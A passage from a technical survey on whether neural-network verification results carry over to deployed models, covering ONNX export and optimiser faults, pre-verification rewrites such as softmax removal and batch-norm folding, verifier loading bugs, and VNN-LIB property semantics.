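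They looked for a pattern in the synthetic mismatches. Correct and incorrect models used almost the same operators, so no single operator explained the mismatches. But 312 of the 320 mismatched models contained a chain of operators that appeared in none of the correct models. For tf2onnx, this is weak evidence because only 43 correct models were available for comparison, and many harmless chains must be missing from such a small group. They also did not test the suspicious chains in isolation.

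Their comparison with the exporters' own test suites is more useful. The mismatched models had only 37 chains in common with the models in those suites, so the developers were hardly testing the combinations that made exported models behave differently from the originals. The 1% figure is therefore little reassurance to an engineer with an unusual architecture.

### Is a difference of 10⁻⁷ an error?

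The threshold is so strict that two outputs of at least 1 pass only if they are identical to the last bit. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart between 1 and 2, and the gaps grow for larger numbers. ONNX doesn't fix the order of additions (see the previous section), so a correct export can easily fail such a test.

Even two PyTorch calculations of the same sum can differ by more than the 10⁻⁷ threshold that Jajal and colleagues applied. A user replying in the forum thread *Difference in inference between pytorch model and exported onnx model* added 10,000 random numbers all at once and then column by column. The two totals differed by 2.3 × 10⁻⁵, over 200 times the threshold. NNSmith's tolerance is 10⁻³, ten thousand times looser than that threshold.

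Some of the 340 mismatches may therefore be harmless rounding. The paper doesn't sort them by size, so we can't tell from the totals how many would remain under a more realistic tolerance. Surprisingly, about 99% of the real exports passed this strict test, possibly because the comparison also allowed a relative error, which would loosen the threshold for large outputs.

In other respects the test was too lenient. Each synthetic model ran on 100 random inputs, and the real models ran only on sample inputs from their owners. If an export is wrong for one input in a thousand, 100 random inputs will miss the fault about 90% of the time. A branch frozen by tracing can cause such a fault. The test also compares f with ONNX Runtime's execution of f*, so a mismatch may come from either the exporter or ONNX Runtime.

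### Conversions between frameworks

Some engineers convert a model from one framework to another instead of exporting it for deployment. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) covers 36 such conversions, taking three image classifiers from each of PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TFLite to the other three. Of these conversions, 11 crashed and another 15 changed some of the labels, or all of them in the worst cases. Jajal and colleagues cite the same group's work as finding failures in 10 of 36, fewer than this paper reports.

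The paper also proposes a method for locating the fault, which compares the original and converted models in stages, examining the conversion tools, stored weights, layer settings and graph structure. In a trial on InceptionV3, one of the three classifiers, the method traced the changed labels to precision errors that a converter had introduced into the weights. Restoring the weights removed the discrepancy.

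*FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) automated both the search for conversion faults and their repair. It repaired 462 of the 755 differences it located, and fixed or improved 14 of 15 faulty conversions. In nine cases, image preparation was decisive. Frameworks may scale pixel values differently, for example, and a correctly converted model gives wrong labels if it receives images in the wrong form. These are not strictly converter faults, but they matter just as much for verification, because the input set has to describe the numbers that reach the network.

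An earlier study, *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022), was more reassuring. It reported a negligible change in accuracy after conversion, with ONNX models closer to the originals than models in Apple's CoreML format. But it converted only five kinds of model, and average accuracy can hide errors, since an error that corrects one label can cancel another that spoils one. Its results may also differ because it converted models into ONNX and CoreML, whereas the framework study had to produce a full working model in another framework.

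### The exporter PyTorch uses now

All these studies examined older software. PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025) describes the new exporter that PyTorch has used by default since version 2.9. The exporter captures the model's tensor operations and the conditions that input shapes must meet for the capture to be valid. It then breaks the operations into a more uniform set, translates them into ONNX and optimises the graph.

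The new exporter is safer mainly because it stops with an error where the older one recorded only one branch and printed a warning. PyTorch 2.11 removed an option to fall back on the older exporter, but users can still choose it explicitly. The new exporter also labels each ONNX node with the PyTorch operation it came from and, where available, the line of source code, so an assessor can trace a suspicious node back to the original program.

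The exporter still turns some values into constants by design. If a model takes an ordinary Python number as an argument, such as a detection threshold of 0.5, the exporter writes that number into the file. PyTorch's *torch.onnx* (2025) explains that the exporter also fixes input sizes to those of the example input unless the user marks them as variable. Fixed sizes suit a verifier, but a fixed threshold is a problem if the product later uses another value.

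PyTorch includes a check that runs the exported file and compares outputs, but it is off by default, though optimisation is on by default. The check, described in PyTorch's *torch.onnx.verification* (2025), reports the largest absolute and relative difference for each output, and the user must decide what is acceptable. It compares intermediate results only on request. It takes its expected values from the captured program, not the original Python model, so it can't find a mistake made during or before the capture.

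### A rewrite that changes the model

An official PyTorch tutorial contains a mistake of this kind. Dupré, in *Export a model with control flow to ONNX*, starts with a small network that reduces three inputs to one number x and passes it to this function:

```
if x.sum():
    return x * 2
return -x
```

The new exporter rejects the model because the branch depends on the data. The tutorial then replaces the "if" with torch.cond, a PyTorch function that puts both branches into the graph, and the export succeeds. But the new condition, x.sum() > 0, is false for negative sums, whereas the original "if x.sum()" is true in Python for any nonzero sum. The printed graphs show the change, with a "not equal" test in the first and a "greater than" test in the second.

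For x = −1, the original function returns −2 and the rewritten one returns 1. Because x is a single number, only zero reaches the second branch, so the original doubles every input. The rewritten function doubles positive numbers and flips the sign of negative ones, so its output is never negative.

The tutorial prints the network's weights, so an example can be calculated by hand. For the input (0, 1, 0), x is about −0.128. The original network returns −0.256 and the exported one returns 0.128. A verifier that handles ONNX's If operator could correctly prove that the exported network never returns a negative output, even though the original does.

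The tutorial concludes that the method "generates a faithful ONNX representation". The exporter did translate the rewritten model faithfully, so its built-in check, which compares the file with a program captured after the rewrite, would find nothing wrong. Comparing the file with the current PyTorch model doesn't help either, because the tutorial overwrites the function inside that model. To detect the change, an engineer would need to save the original model's outputs before editing it, and include at least one case where x is negative.

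This teaching model isn't safety-critical, but it shows how a model can change silently when an error message forces someone to rewrite it.

*Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) describes export problems in two models intended for a small onboard computer. One model, GLiDE 0.8B, used an operation that the export route didn't support. The researchers stopped there rather than substitute a different attention mechanism, which would have made it a different model. In the other, Liquid d1, they rewrote one unsupported call and compared the exported model with the original on ten questions. Both made the same choice on all ten, but on two questions their probabilities differed by up to 0.00207, more than the tolerance of 0.001 that the researchers had set in advance. Ten matching choices are weak evidence that the rewrite preserved the model's behavior, and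 the property being verified may well depend on the probabilities.

### Recent measurements

The latest results for standard models are encouraging. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier for several runtimes, using PyTorch 2.11, where the new exporter is the default. No decisions changed in the 34 conversions that kept full 32-bit precision, 20 of which were for ONNX Runtime or TensorRT. The tests used 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. If future images resemble those in the test, the share of changed decisions is below 0.04% for each image conversion, with 95% confidence.

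The scores behind the decisions did change, by up to 4.5 × 10⁻³. Jajal and colleagues would have counted such a conversion as wrong, since that is 45,000 times their threshold. If every score can shift that much, the right label's proven lead can shrink by up to 0.009.

Rane also found five converter defects while following the documented instructions. All five caused an error message, though two did so only when the runtime loaded the finished file. None silently changed a full-precision model. However, these models had well-known architectures, and the synthetic tests suggest that exporters do worse on unfamiliar ones.

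When a model acts repeatedly on its surroundings, each output affects the next input, so small differences can build up. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compares PyTorch and ONNX versions of SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. Over 300 attempts at one set of tasks, the PyTorch version succeeded 56.7% of the time and the ONNX version 33.0%. On a second set, the two were almost equal, at 73.3% and 74.0%. The experiment did not isolate the cause of the gap on the first set, which may come from the export, the runtime or the code that connects the model to the robot.

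## When is a network changed before it is verified?

A correctly exported ONNX file may still be changed before it reaches the verifier. Engineers edit it if the verifier doesn't support an operator or if the property language can't express what they want to prove, and optimisers rewrite it for speed. Each change replaces f* with a new function. A verdict on the new function applies to f* if the two are equal on every input that the property covers. It can also apply if they differ only in ways that don't affect the property, but someone has to show this for each change.

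### Missing operators

Verifiers have only ever supported part of ONNX. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021) counted 12 supported operators in the verifier Marabou and 15 in nnenum. Their tool, DNNV, rewrites a network N into a network N′ that the chosen verifier can read, and requires N(x) = N′(x) for every input x. It also rewrites properties in a similar way, and together these changes raised the share of existing benchmarks that verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%.

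Verifiers have come to support more kinds of network since then, but some support more than others. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition, Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU. Agate supports most common ONNX operators, but not those whose output shape depends on the input, as in some slicing operations. The winner, α,β-CROWN, handles recurrent networks, transformers and functions such as sine and sigmoid, so its users have less reason to edit a model. Anyone who wants to check its result with a more limited tool may have to edit the model for that tool, and the two results then apply to different files.

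Engineers can build a layer by hand before verification, as Airbus Helicopters did with an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one time step to the next. More often, they remove or replace part of the network.

### Dropping the final softmax

Many classifiers end with Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It divides by the same sum for every class, so a class with a higher score always gets a higher probability. Removing it doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so a local robustness property holds for the shortened network exactly when it holds for the full one.

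If the softmax is removed before verification, a bound on a probability no longer applies directly to the network's outputs, which are now scores. The scores (2, 1) and (2, −3) both rank the first class highest, but the softmax would give it probabilities of 0.73 and 0.99, respectively. With two classes, an engineer can restate the bound exactly in terms of the scores. For example, the first class has a probability of at least 0.9 exactly when its score exceeds the second's by at least ln 9, or about 2.20.

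With k classes, the softmax probability of a class depends on the margins by which its logit exceeds each of the others. The probability is at least 0.9 if every margin is at least ln(9(k − 1)), which is about 4.39 for ten classes, so this stricter property can be verified instead. However, a counterexample to the stricter property may still satisfy the original one. For example, if one margin is 2.5 and the others are 20, the probability is about 0.92. The engineer should therefore run any counterexample through the original network.

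Removing softmax preserves the ranking of classes, with a small exception caused by rounding. The scores 0 and −0.00000001 are different, but in 32-bit arithmetic e raised to either one is 1, so softmax gives both classes a probability of 0.5. The deployed network therefore reports a tie where the verified network, which has no softmax, ranks the first class higher.

This applies only to a softmax at the end of the network. Transformers also use softmax inside their attention layers, and later layers compute with the results. Removing an attention softmax produces a network whose output ranking has no simple relation to the original one.

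### Replacing max pooling with ReLU

Max pooling shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each window. *CAPM* (2024) rewrites it using the identity

max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + b,

in which the first term on the right is a ReLU. If a is 5 and b is 3, the result is 2 + 3 = 5. If a is 3 and b is 5, it is 0 + 5 = 5. A 2×2 window takes three such steps, each comparing one more pixel with the largest so far. In exact arithmetic the new function equals the old one everywhere, so every verdict carries over.

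This version has to carry b past the ReLU unchanged. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) passes b through a ReLU of its own, in a conversion for the early verifier Reluplex, which didn't support max pooling:

max(a, b) = max(a − b, 0) + max(b − l, 0) + l.

Here l is a lower bound on b that the engineer computes in advance. If b falls below l, the formula is wrong: for l = −2, a = 1 and b = −3, it gives 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 instead of 1. The converted network equals the original only on inputs where the bound holds, so someone who later reuses the file to check a larger input set may verify a different function. If the pooling layer comes straight after a ReLU, its inputs are never negative and l = 0 is always safe.

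The conversion also makes verification harder, because the second formula needs six ReLUs for every 2×2 window. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017) presented a verifier that handles max pooling directly, partly to avoid adding these ReLUs.

Max pooling never rounds, because it only copies one of its inputs, but its replacement can. For a = 0.1 and b = −100,000,000, computing a − b in 32-bit arithmetic gives 100,000,000, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Adding b then gives 0 instead of 0.1. Values this far apart are unlikely in a trained network, but the example shows that mathematically equal functions can give different results on a computer.

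### Fixing shapes and cutting the network

An engineer may fix the open input dimensions in a model file before verification, for instance at one image of 224×224 pixels. The network still computes the same function for inputs of that size, but the proof covers only that size. This is harmless as long as the product uses the same size.

Some sizes depend on the data and can't be fixed in advance, as when an object detector returns one box for each object it finds. The engineer can instead cut the network before the step that sets the size and verify the raw outputs. In the competition's YOLO benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the network outputs 845 candidate boxes, five for each cell of a 13×13 grid. The property holds if at least one box still predicts the right object with enough confidence. The proof doesn't cover any later step that chooses among the boxes, so even if the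 verdict is right, the product can still miss the object if that step discards the only correct box.

Engineers also remove the first part of some networks before verification. The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots that must recognise certain questions, such as whether the user is talking to a machine. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small two-layer classifier reads 30 numbers per sentence. The verified file contains only the classifier. To define the input set, the benchmark's designers generated variations of a sentence, converted them into numbers and took the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier can prove that the classifier is right everywhere in the box. Whether a new variation falls inside the box depends on the language model, which nobody has verified.

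### Merging networks

To state a property of several networks, users of the older VNN-LIB had to merge them into one file. If the connections are right, the merged network computes exactly the composition of its parts. Roy and colleagues note that merging also has a practical drawback, because a verifier that receives two copies of a network in one file can't share calculations between them.

Often one of the merged parts never runs in the product. The LinearizeNN benchmark concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. Its designers put an image generator in front of the controller, so the merged network takes four numbers instead of an image: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A "holds" verdict covers only the images that the generator produces from those numbers. The real camera will record others, which the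 proof does not cover even if the engineers merged the files correctly.

The replacement may also be an approximation. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark is about the stability of a controller for a small drone with four rotors. Its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them, so that the verified network would use only ReLU. A proof of stability then applies to the approximation, and extending it to the real equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

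Sometimes part of the property is added to the network. In LinearizeNN, the controller's output must stay close to a linear function of its input, a requirement the older VNN-LIB couldn't express. The designers added a connection that copies the input to the output, followed by a linear layer that computes the comparison. The ml4acopf benchmark, about power grids, has a second component that calculates how badly a predicted solution violates physical limits. This calculation needs sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB lacked.

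DNNV automates this kind of change. In an example from Shriver and colleagues, a clothing classifier must not score "pullover" below "sneaker" whenever it labels an image a coat. DNNV appends layers that classify each output as a violation or not, which turns the requirement into an ordinary robustness property. The original network stays intact inside the new one, so the risk is a mistake in the added layers, which would result in a correct proof of the wrong requirement.

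VNN-LIB 2.0 allows a property to refer to several networks, which removes one reason for merging them. But the grammar given by Roy and colleagues has only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the sines and cosines of ml4acopf would still have to go into the network.

### Verifying a substitute

After some changes, a proof about the new network doesn't apply to the original. The NN4Sys benchmark includes a learned index, which predicts where a database stores a record. The original index is a tree of networks, in which the first network's output determines which one is used next. According to Ladner and colleagues, verifiers couldn't conveniently handle that selection step, so the designers trained one larger network to replace the whole tree.

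The competition's vision transformers have fewer layers and attention heads than usual, and they use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation is a linear function plus a constant, because it scales its input by stored numbers. Layer normalisation divides by a quantity calculated from each input, so no stored numbers can make the two equal. The YOLO benchmark likewise replaces the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. These substitutions are reasonable in a benchmark for comparing verifiers, but they would be a serious flaw in a safety argument for the original product.

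A change can preserve the function exactly and still affect the verdict. ReluSplitter, another benchmark in the competition, rewrites networks into equivalent ones that are deliberately harder to verify. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative over the input set, a verifier can treat that ReLU as linear. ReluSplitter replaces such neurons with others whose inputs can have either sign, so the verifier has more cases to consider. The property is true of both networks or of neither, but a tool may prove it for one and run out of time on the other. A rewrite in the opposite direction could make a proof possible, so engineers have a legitimate reason to rewrite a network into an equivalent form.

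### Automatic rewrites

Optimisers change networks automatically. They precompute any part of the graph that depends only on stored numbers (constant folding). They remove dead nodes, whose results nothing uses, and dropout nodes, which set randomly chosen values to zero during training but do nothing afterwards. They also fuse neighbouring operators, for example by absorbing an addition into the bias of the convolution before it. Done correctly, these changes preserve the network's function in exact arithmetic.

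ONNX Runtime groups its optimisations into three levels and applies all of them by default each time a program loads a model. The basic level includes the rewrites just described, the extended level adds more complex fusions for particular processors, and the last level rearranges data in memory. The rewritten graph exists only in memory unless the user sets an option to save it. ONNX Runtime also has its own file format, ORT, and the script that converts models to it applies the basic optimisations by default, according to ONNX Runtime's *ORT Format Model Runtime Optimization*. ONNX Runtime's *ORT model format* lists an option that also saves the optimised model as an ONNX file.

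| Step | Rewrites by default | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Export from PyTorch | Graph optimisation | The exported file, with labels naming the original operations |
| Running the ONNX Optimizer | Fusion and elimination | A new ONNX file |
| Conversion to ORT format | Basic level | The converted file, plus an ONNX copy on request |
| Loading in ONNX Runtime | All three levels | None, unless the user asks for a copy |

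A few optimisations deliberately change the function a network computes. Hugging Face's *Optimum documentation* describes four optimisation levels that a user can choose when exporting a model. The third replaces GELU with an approximation, and the fourth also uses lower-precision numbers in parts of the network. In ONNX Runtime, the GELU approximation is off by default. Its attention fusion also uses an approximation on graphics processors, but ONNX Runtime's documentation doesn't list that one as off. The documentation calls the effect on accuracy negligible because a question-answering model's score changed only from 87.05 to 87.03. That score is an average over a test set, but someone verifying the network needs a bound on how much the output changes for every input.

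ONNX Runtime rewrites a model when loading it, so an engineer who compares a verifier's outputs with ONNX Runtime's is comparing them with those of the rewritten graph. Turning the optimisations off tests the file more directly. For the deployed product, it is better to save the graph after the basic optimisations, verify that file, and run it with further optimisation disabled. The basic rewrites generally produce a valid ONNX graph, so a verifier should be able to read it, but the product loses the speed gains of the higher optimisation levels.

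### Folding batch normalisation

Batch normalisation is worth working through because optimisers and verifiers both fold it into the layer before it, and because a single wrong constant changes the result. Suppose a layer computes z = Wx + b. After training, batch normalisation turns z into

y = γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

The mean μ and variance σ² are stored estimates from training, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Substituting Wx + b for z and collecting the terms that contain x gives

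y = W′x + b′, with W′ = γW/√(σ² + ε) and b′ = γ(b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

One layer with weights W′ and bias b′ therefore replaces two. DNNV uses this rewrite so that verifiers that don't support batch normalisation can read networks that contain it.

Folding batch normalization into a layer's weights is correct only with the right ε. Take γ = 1 and σ² = 0.001. If ε is 0.001, the weights are multiplied by 1/√0.002, or about 22.4. If a tool uses 0.00001 instead of the stored value, the factor is 1/√0.00101, or about 31.5, which is 41% too large. With a variance of 1, the same mistake changes the factor by only 0.05%. The error could go unnoticed in most of a network but be large in the few channels whose values barely vary.

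A verifier can produce a false proof if it uses a larger ε in batch normalization than the file specifies. Suppose a layer computes y = γ(Wx + b − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β, with W = 0.1, γ = 1, σ² = 0.001, b = μ = β = 0, and x between 0 and 1. If the file specifies ε = 0.00001 but the verifier uses 0.001, the verifier computes an upper bound of 2.24 and proves that y stays below 2.5, although y reaches 3.15 in the network in the file.

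Whether folding preserves the network's output also depends on the surrounding graph. If another node also uses z, folding the normalisation into the layer changes that node's input. If the normalisation comes before a convolution with zero padding, a simple fold gives wrong values at the edge of the image, because it in effect normalises the padding zeros, which the original network adds after normalising.

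Even a correct fold is exact only in real arithmetic, and computers round. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, with W = 0.333, x = 9 and a factor of 22.4. Without folding, 0.333 × 9 rounds to 3.00, and multiplying by 22.4 gives 67.2. With folding, W′ = 0.333 × 22.4 rounds to 7.46, and multiplying by 9 gives 67.1. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, so the differences are far smaller, but they occur throughout the network.

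### Tests of ONNX optimisers

In *DiTOX*, Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, a tool from the ONNX project that has 47 kinds of rewrite, called passes. The popular ONNX Simplifier builds on it. They applied the default passes to 130 public models and ran the original and optimised versions on the same data, including 5,500 images. If the outputs differed, they applied each pass separately to find the one responsible.

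The optimiser crashed or produced an invalid file for 12 of the 130 models (9.2%). After optimisation, 28 of 93 image classifiers ranked some labels differently, as did 5 of 30 models for detecting or outlining objects. The highest-ranked label never changed. The largest differences were in a version of the classifier ResNet50, at 2% for the top five labels and 13% for the top ten.

Louloudakis and Rajan traced the label changes to two faults. The first was that the pass that folds batch normalisation into a convolution sometimes produced a series of nodes that computed the normalisation formula, instead of a single convolution with new weights. The second was that the optimiser raised the file format's version number without warning in models with opsets 7 to 9.

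The paper treats any difference as a fault because these rewrites don't alter numeric precision. That is too strict, because a rewrite can change the rounding even if every number keeps its precision. A tiny change is enough to swap the labels in ninth and tenth place if their scores are almost equal. Rounding may also explain how a version number can affect the output. Under the newer format, a caller may replace stored weights that the file also lists as inputs, so ONNX Runtime can't calculate with them in advance and may round at different points. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

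The results for object detectors are harder to attribute to rounding. For YOLOv3, the boxes from the original and optimised models overlapped by only about 85% on average, although the labels agreed. A proof that one model keeps an object's box in the right place might not hold for the other. The unchanged top labels are more reassuring for local robustness, but the test images were ordinary photographs. A verifier must also cover inputs where two labels are nearly tied, and a small change in the scores can change the top label.

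The evidence on ONNX Runtime's own optimiser is more limited. In the student project *OTX*, Narsipur ran 15 models at each optimisation level on a graphics processor and found no change in accuracy, though two models failed to run at the extended level. Among the models whose graphs changed appreciably, the number of nodes fell on average by 22% at the basic level and 47% at the extended level. But accuracy is a much weaker test than the ranking of labels, since most of the changes in *DiTOX* would not have affected accuracy.

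Artificial models could test the optimiser more thoroughly, as they did for exporters. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) collected graph patterns from the developers' own optimiser tests for ONNX Runtime and the compiler TVM, and used them to generate new models likely to trigger a rewrite. In these models, a pattern from the tests can appear within a graph that the developers never tried.

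Comparing outputs before and after a rewrite can also miss some faults. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) found that some faults appear only when a program runs the compiled model repeatedly, while most testing tools run it once. The study concerns PyTorch's compiler, not ONNX, but a controller that runs many times a second would be exposed to any fault of this kind.

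## How does a verifier read the model and the property, and what goes wrong?

After engineers edit an ONNX file, the verifier has to build the function v from it and match the variables in the property to v's inputs and outputs. A mistake in either step produces a proof about the wrong network or the wrong inputs. Verifiers load models in quite different ways, and until recently they matched properties to models largely by convention.

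### From the file to an internal representation

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, analyses PyTorch models. PyTorch has no official importer for ONNX files, so the α,β-CROWN team uses a customised version of an open-source converter that rebuilds the network in PyTorch. A library called auto_LiRPA then computes bounds on the output of each operator. A network trained in PyTorch therefore goes to ONNX and back again before verification, and it can change in either direction. The converter has a debugging option that compares each intermediate value with the one from ONNX Runtime. This helps to find the operator where the two first differ, but the user has to switch it on.

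NNV, from Vanderbilt University, runs in MATLAB. NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support* recommends using MATLAB's own importer to turn the ONNX file into a MATLAB network, then converting that network into NNV's format with a function called matlab2nnv. During import, the user states what each input dimension means. For example, the code BCSS stands for batch, channel and two spatial dimensions. A correct file can therefore still lead to a wrong model if the user specifies the dimensions incorrectly.

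*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the Marabou team's description of its tool. Users load a network through a Python or C++ interface, and Marabou turns it into a list of constraints. For instance, a ReLU with input z and output y can become three conditions: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and either y = 0 or y = z. The list also includes the property's failure condition, so any solution to the whole list is a counterexample. For vision transformers, Marabou's competition version first computed bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which required another translation.

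PyRAT, from CEA, passes sets of possible values through the network as zonotopes, which record how values depend on each other. If a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, a zonotope stores it as 1 + 0.1e, with e between −1 and 1. Computing a − a then gives exactly 0, whereas plain intervals would give a range from −0.2 to 0.2. According to the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues collected, PyRAT also accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on a CPU.

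A verifier of this kind typically computes each operator's output for a single input when it searches for a counterexample, and bounds the output for a whole set of inputs when it tries to prove the property. The code for these two tasks can be inconsistent. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, checks for this by running the network on sample inputs and testing whether the results fall within the computed bounds. The check can't reveal a mistake in loading the file, because the sample results and the bounds would come from the same misread model.

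### An ignored stride in average pooling

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) found a bug of this kind in auto_LiRPA. The library assumed that the stride in average pooling, which is the distance the window moves between positions, always equals the width of the window. When the two differed, the library computed wrong bounds without an error message. The assumption matches PyTorch's default, but ONNX's default stride is 1.

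For example, given five values, x0 to x4, average pooling with a window of two and a stride of three outputs the average of x0 and x1 and the average of x3 and x4. If a tool uses a stride of two instead, its second output is the average of x2 and x3. The next layer accepts either version because both have two outputs. If x4 ranges from 0 to 9 and the other values from 0 to 1, the correct second output can reach (1 + 9)/2 = 5, but the tool computes a maximum of 1 and "proves" that both outputs stay below 2.

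α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both use the auto_LiRPA library, and both reported "holds" for networks with known counterexamples. The file stated the right stride, but the library had a bug in the code that computes bounds, one step after loading. Where the bug occurred makes no difference to the user, since the verifier still analysed a function other than f*. Zhou and colleagues gave their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix.

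The shared library also makes agreement among several verifiers less reassuring. SuperSimple, the minimal verifier in the 2026 competition, builds on auto_LiRPA too, so three of the thirteen entrants could have made the same mistake. A second verifier is a good check only if it shares neither the loader nor the bound computation with the first. Writing one has become much easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the coding tool Claude Code. It came second in 2026 and does not appear in the table of incorrect results.

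### A property file describes the failure

The competition used version 1.0 of the property language VNN-LIB for several years. In this version, X_0, X_1 and so on stand for the network's inputs, and Y_0, Y_1 and so on for its outputs. A file consists of assertions about these variables, such as "X_0 is at least 0" or "Y_0 is at most Y_1".

The assertions describe a counterexample, not the desired behaviour. To prove that an output never exceeds 2, the author asserts that it is greater than 2. If no input satisfies all the assertions, the property holds. Suppose the author mistakenly asserts the desired condition, that the output is at most 2, and the network's output is always above 2. No input satisfies the assertions, so the verifier reports "holds" for a property that every input violates.

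The correct direction of an inequality also depends on how the product uses the outputs. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, but in the collision-avoidance benchmark ACAS Xu, the smallest of the five outputs determines the advice to the pilot. Someone used to classifiers could easily reverse the inequality when writing the property, and the verifier would not report an error.

### Which input is X_1?

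Most networks for images take a table or a larger array as input, while VNN-LIB 1.0 numbers the inputs in a single list. The author of the property and the verifier have to flatten the array in the same order. Take an image with two channels, a and b, and two pixels, 0 and 1:

| Order | X_0 | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By channel | a0 | a1 | b0 | b1 |
| By pixel | a0 | b0 | a1 | b1 |

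Suppose the network computes a1 − b0, and the property is that the output is never above 0. The property's author numbers the inputs by pixel and lets X_1 range from 0 to 1 and X_2 from 2 to 3. Then b0 is between 0 and 1 and a1 is between 2 and 3, so the output lies between 2 − 1 = 1 and 3 − 0 = 3, and the property fails for every input. A verifier that numbers the inputs by channel assigns the range 0 to 1 to a1 and the range 2 to 3 to b0. It computes an output between −3 and −1 and reports "holds". Checking only the first and last variables would not reveal the mistake, because X_0 and X_3 refer to the same values in both orders.

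Some properties can't reveal the mistake either. A greyscale image has one channel, so the two orders are the same. The order also doesn't matter if every input has the same bounds, as in the competition's TLL benchmark, where both inputs range from −2 to 2. With a colour photograph, the mistake is likely to be obvious. The network would probably misclassify the scrambled picture, and the verifier would return a counterexample that makes no sense.

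The verifier also has to know whether the values are ordered by row or by column. If X_0 to X_3 fill a 2×2 image row by row, the top row contains X_0 and X_1. MATLAB fills columns first, which would put X_0 and X_2 in the top row and flip the image across its diagonal. NNV loads the bounds of a property as two plain lists, and the user declares the order of the model's dimensions in a separate step, so either the code or the user has to rearrange the values correctly.

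VNN-LIB 1.0 has no formal syntax and no formal semantics that could settle a dispute about such a reading. Each team wrote its own parser, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers accepted incompatible variants of the language as a result. Even in 2026, the parser in the new verifier Agate did not support strict inequalities such as "greater than 2".

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 defines

Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced the new version on 14 December 2025, together with shared libraries that parse and type-check property files. A property file, or query, now begins by declaring each network with the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. After a line with the version number, the property from the two-pixel example could look like this:

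```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2,2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(assert (>= X[1,0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1,0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[0,1] 2.0))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 3.0))
(assert (>  Y[0]   0.0))
```

If the model's first dimension is the channel, X[1,0] is b0 and X[0,1] is a1. The indices refer to positions in the model's input array, so nobody has to flatten it. The type checker rejects out-of-range indices, expressions with too few indices, comparisons between different number types, and constants such as 0.5 where the network uses integers.

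Defining what a query means was harder, because part of the meaning comes from the ONNX model, and ONNX has no formal semantics. Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, a list of everything a model format must supply before a query makes sense. The list includes the available number types, a way to refer to a node's output, and rules for deciding whether a model fits a declaration. The most important item is a function that maps each model to the mathematical function it computes. Together, these give a query an exact meaning. It is satisfiable if some choice of inputs makes all the assertions true when each output variable takes the value the model computes.

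Each ONNX opset corresponds to its own network theory. The query doesn't specify an opset, so the verifier has to read it from the model file. The verifier should stop with an error if a query involves files with different opsets. The opset matters for operators such as Softmax, where the same query can be true under opset 11 and false under opset 13.

Roy and colleagues also formalised the standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its definitions are consistent. The formalisation can't show that a verifier computes convolution correctly, because the standard leaves it to others, such as the SONNX group, to define what ONNX models mean.

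### Permission to ignore rounding

Many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, although the deployed network computes with rounded ones. VNN-LIB 1.0 gave users no way to specify which arithmetic they meant. In version 2.0, a query that declares float32 inputs and outputs is about 32-bit arithmetic, so a proof that ignores rounding doesn't fully answer it. If the user instead gives every variable the type "real", the verifier may analyse the network in exact arithmetic, and the user accepts that the result may be wrong for the deployed network.

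This compromise is sensible, since declaring most existing verifiers non-compliant would have helped nobody, but it has a less obvious drawback. For a "real" query, the checker only requires the shapes of the model's inputs and outputs to match the declaration, and ignores the number types in the file. A model that uses 8-bit integers therefore passes, even though a sum that exceeds their range can produce a far larger error than ordinary rounding.

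### What remains up to the user

A query doesn't name a specific ONNX file, so the user has to choose the right one. The user also has to declare the inputs in the same order as the file, because the verifier ignores their names and matches them by position.

The type checker catches inputs in the wrong order only if they differ in type or shape. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a network takes an image and ten numbers of metadata, and swapping them would cause an error. But suppose a network takes the speeds of two vehicles, "own" and "other", each as a single 32-bit number, and computes own − other. The query restricts own to 50–60 and other to 80–90, and the property to prove is that the result is negative. If a new export lists the inputs in the opposite order, the verifier uses 80–90 for own and 50–60 for other, and wrongly reports a violation. If the query had instead restricted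 own to 80–90 and other to 50–60, the same mix-up would make the verifier wrongly report that the property holds.

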